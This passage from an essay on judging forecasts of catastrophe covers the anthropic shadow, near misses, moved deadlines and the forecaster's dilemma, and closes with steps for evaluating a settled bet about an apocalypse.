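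The anthropic shadow doesn't affect evidence about disasters with many survivors. If a pandemic had killed 15% of humanity, people would know, so its absence is ordinary evidence on any view of the shadow. Whether a new kind of AI arrived or a government adopted a treaty is ordinary evidence too. Ćirković and colleagues apply their correction mainly to asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and solar flares, where estimates rely on the Earth's record. They note that deep history usually provides little evidence about human-made dangers.

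Thomas also rejects the correction that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall tested for their upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. They worried that a species might need a long safe period before it could study its own past, so that any species able to do so would find one. Thomas answers that if humans needed 200,000 years to reach that point, the fact that they reached it is evidence of a low risk.

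### A long list of failed apocalypses

Some people treat humanity's survival so far as a general argument against new warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI, and concludes that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* considers the reply that modern warnings rest on much better arguments than older ones did.

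The list is evidence, because in a world full of large risks there would probably be nobody to write it. Its strength depends on the probabilities the old forecasters gave. If five people had each correctly given a different catastrophe a 90% chance in five separate windows, humanity would have had one chance in 100,000 of surviving them all. At 20% each, the chance would have been 33%, and at 1% each, 95%. The list is therefore strong evidence against confident forecasters and almost none against someone who says 1%. It is also weak evidence about a new danger that works quite differently from the old ones.

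### Near misses

A close call, such as a false nuclear alarm that one officer chose to ignore, can be evidence for the pessimist even if the window ends safely. Suppose she puts the chance of a close call at 40% and thinks half of close calls end in catastrophe, so her forecast is 20%. The optimist puts the chance of a close call at 2% and thinks one in 20 ends in catastrophe, so his forecast is 0.1%.

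If there is no close call, the evidence favours him by 1.6 to one, because he gave that outcome 98% and she gave it 60%. If there is a close call and humanity survives it, the evidence favours her by more than ten to one, because she gave that outcome 20% and he gave it 1.9%. A reader who had trusted them equally would then give her forecast a weight of 91%, even though the catastrophe she feared didn't happen.

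A survived close call also suggests that such events are less deadly than people feared. Ćirković and colleagues give a formula that handles both effects. It assumes at most one disaster per period and starts by treating every possible disaster rate and every possible death rate as equally likely. The table shows the formula's average estimates for a fifth period after humanity has survived four.

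| Disasters survived in four periods | Chance of a disaster in the next | Chance that it kills everyone | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 83% | 17% | 13.9% |

The first close call raises the estimated risk by a third, but later ones add little because each also makes the disasters look easier to survive. The estimated risks are high only because the formula uses no prior information about volcanoes, missiles or anything else. The formula also needs no correction for the anthropic shadow, because its estimate of the disaster rate follows the frequency in the record, as Thomas says it should.

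If the window closes without a catastrophe, close calls are hard to score because a pessimist can describe a minor fault as a narrow escape, and an optimist can treat a real narrow escape as proof that the safeguards worked. The two might agree on a definition beforehand, such as a government ordering nuclear missiles prepared for launch because of a false alarm. Without a definition, a judge should give close calls very little weight.

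### Moving the deadline

A pessimist whose deadline has passed will often name a new one, which can be consistent with the original forecast. An engineer who is sure that a dam has a constant 20% chance of failing every five years should still say 20% after five safe years. But few people can be that sure of a hazard rate. A forecaster who starts out thinking the five-year risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% should lower her forecast for the next window from 10% to 9% after one safe window, and to 5% after five safe windows.

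The best test is whether the new forecast follows from the old one. Suppose a forecaster gave a catastrophe a 60% chance by the end of 2031, 20% in the following five years, and 20% for later or never. If 2031 passes without a catastrophe, 40 points remain, and 20 of them fall in the next five years, so she should give that period 50%. If she says 80%, she needs new evidence. If she had published only the 60%, nobody could tell whether her new figure was a sensible revision or an excuse.

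When a forecaster moves her deadline, the first miss should still count in her score. Suppose this forecaster gives a 60% chance of catastrophe in the first window and 50% in the second, and no catastrophe happens in either. She gave that outcome a probability of 40% × 50%, or 20%, the same as she originally gave to "later or never". If her second forecast is 80% instead, she gave it 8%. A rival who said 1% both times gave it 98%, so the evidence favours the rival by about 5 to 1 in the first case and 12 to 1 in the second.

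Some forecasters may never have believed the early deadlines they gave. The impatience that Hoga and Lehmann studied gives them a reason to exaggerate the chance of an early event, and when the event doesn't happen, they can repeat the forecast with a later date.

A vivid scenario with an early date can also discredit people who never believed in that date. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* expects "unfortunate social accounting" if the public comes to think that AI researchers confidently predicted short timelines. The commenter would also like to see detailed scenarios with longer timelines. These would help, particularly if each came with a probability, because readers could then see in 2028 whether the early scenario had been its writers' main forecast or one possibility among several.

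### Judging forecasts only after disasters

Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate if the public judges them mainly after disasters. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how much they can gain by doing so. It compares three forecasters on 10,000 simulated outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
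|---|---|---|
| Uses all the available information | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Adds 2.5 to the best forecast every time | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The third forecaster is by far the worst overall but the best on extreme cases. Extreme outcomes are usually partly bad luck that nobody could have foreseen, so even an ideal forecast tends to fall short of them, and a forecaster who always exaggerates comes closer. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that selecting forecasts by outcome is enough to create this bias. A shop that examines only the days when it ran out of strawberries will conclude that its forecasts are too low, even if they are right on average.

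The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose ten disasters occur in 1,000 cases, and one forecaster says 1% every time while another says 50%. On the ten disasters alone, their Brier scores are about 0.98 and 0.25, so the second forecaster looks much better, since lower scores are better. On all 1,000 cases, the scores are about 0.01 and 0.25, and the first forecaster does much better.

The penalties for missing a disaster can be severe. An Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were acquitted on appeal, and Italy's supreme court upheld their acquittal in 2015. After a trial like that, experts would be tempted to warn too often.

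Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, as a calibration check does. A judge should look at every forecast of about 5%, not just the ones followed by a disaster.

Human extinction produces the opposite bias, which always favours forecasters who give it zero probability. A catastrophe that leaves survivors can produce either bias, because people praise those who dismissed it until it happens, then praise those who predicted it every year.

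### Unequal stakes for reputation

Scoring forecasts by the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the unit of credit from Christiano and Yudkowsky's olympiad bet, shows how unequal the stakes are. If a pessimist gives extinction a 20% chance and an optimist gives it 0.1%, the optimist gains 0.32 bits if humanity survives. The pessimist would gain 7.6 bits if humanity went extinct, but nobody would be alive to score the forecast.

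For an ordinary event, she would be glad to compete on these terms, because by her own probabilities she would expect to gain 0.2 × 7.6 − 0.8 × 0.32, or about 1.3 bits. For extinction, she loses 0.32 bits if it doesn't happen and gains nothing if it does. So even a pessimist who has estimated the risk perfectly should expect her reputation to fall. The optimist risks nothing by being overconfident, because nobody will be alive to blame him if he is badly wrong.

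The prospect of ridicule probably keeps some moderate pessimists quiet and leaves the public argument to people who don't mind it. Under a logarithmic score, if no catastrophe occurs, someone who said 20% should lose about a third of a bit and someone who said 90% more than three bits, but newspapers are likely to call both wrong. A frightening forecast can also bring pessimists attention, donations and influence years before the deadline, which may partly make up for the ridicule.

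Many pessimists say they would be delighted to be wrong. Violet Hour, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this can mean two things. A pessimist would obviously like the danger to pass in a way that leaves her forecast looking reasonable for its time. It is less clear that she would like to learn that her forecast had been unreasonable. If she gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and the window closes without one, that outcome alone shows only that she was wrong in the first sense. To show that her forecast was unreasonable, a critic needs something more, such as evidence she ignored at the time or probabilities that contradicted one another.

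### How to judge a settled bet

Someone who wants to learn from a bet after the deadline, as well as settle it, can take these steps.

1. **Separate the payment from the verdict.** In the same prepaid bet, a pessimist who believed 40% and one who believed 99% owe the same sum. Compared with a forecast near zero, survival counts against the first by 1.7 to one and against the second by 100 to one.
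2. **Find the probabilities that the parties published before the window opened.** If there are none, use the bound that the terms imply, as long as the bettor wanted only the money. If the terms show that a pessimist believed at least 36%, for example, survival counts against her by at least 1.6 to one, compared with a forecast near zero.
3. **Check whether the precondition arrived.** If it didn't, judge the parties only on timing. If it did, judge them separately on timing and on how dangerous it proved to be.
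4. **Look for close calls and safeguards.** Count those that the parties defined in advance, using the probabilities they gave at the time. Be sceptical of any that either side proposes only after the deadline.
5. **Update from the odds you held before the deadline.** If you trusted the optimist twice as much as the pessimist and the evidence favours him by 1.25 to one, you should now trust him 2.5 times as much. Use each piece of evidence once. If you have already scored the precondition and the survival that followed it, don't count survival again.
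6. **Compare each party's new forecast with the old one.** A pessimist who moves her deadline should be able to derive the new probability from what she wrote before, or name the evidence that changed it. An optimist who said that a close call would worry him should be more worried if there was one.
7. **Add the result to each person's full record.** Include the forecasts that nobody remembers, group them by the probability given, and count several forecasts about the same quiet years as one piece of evidence.
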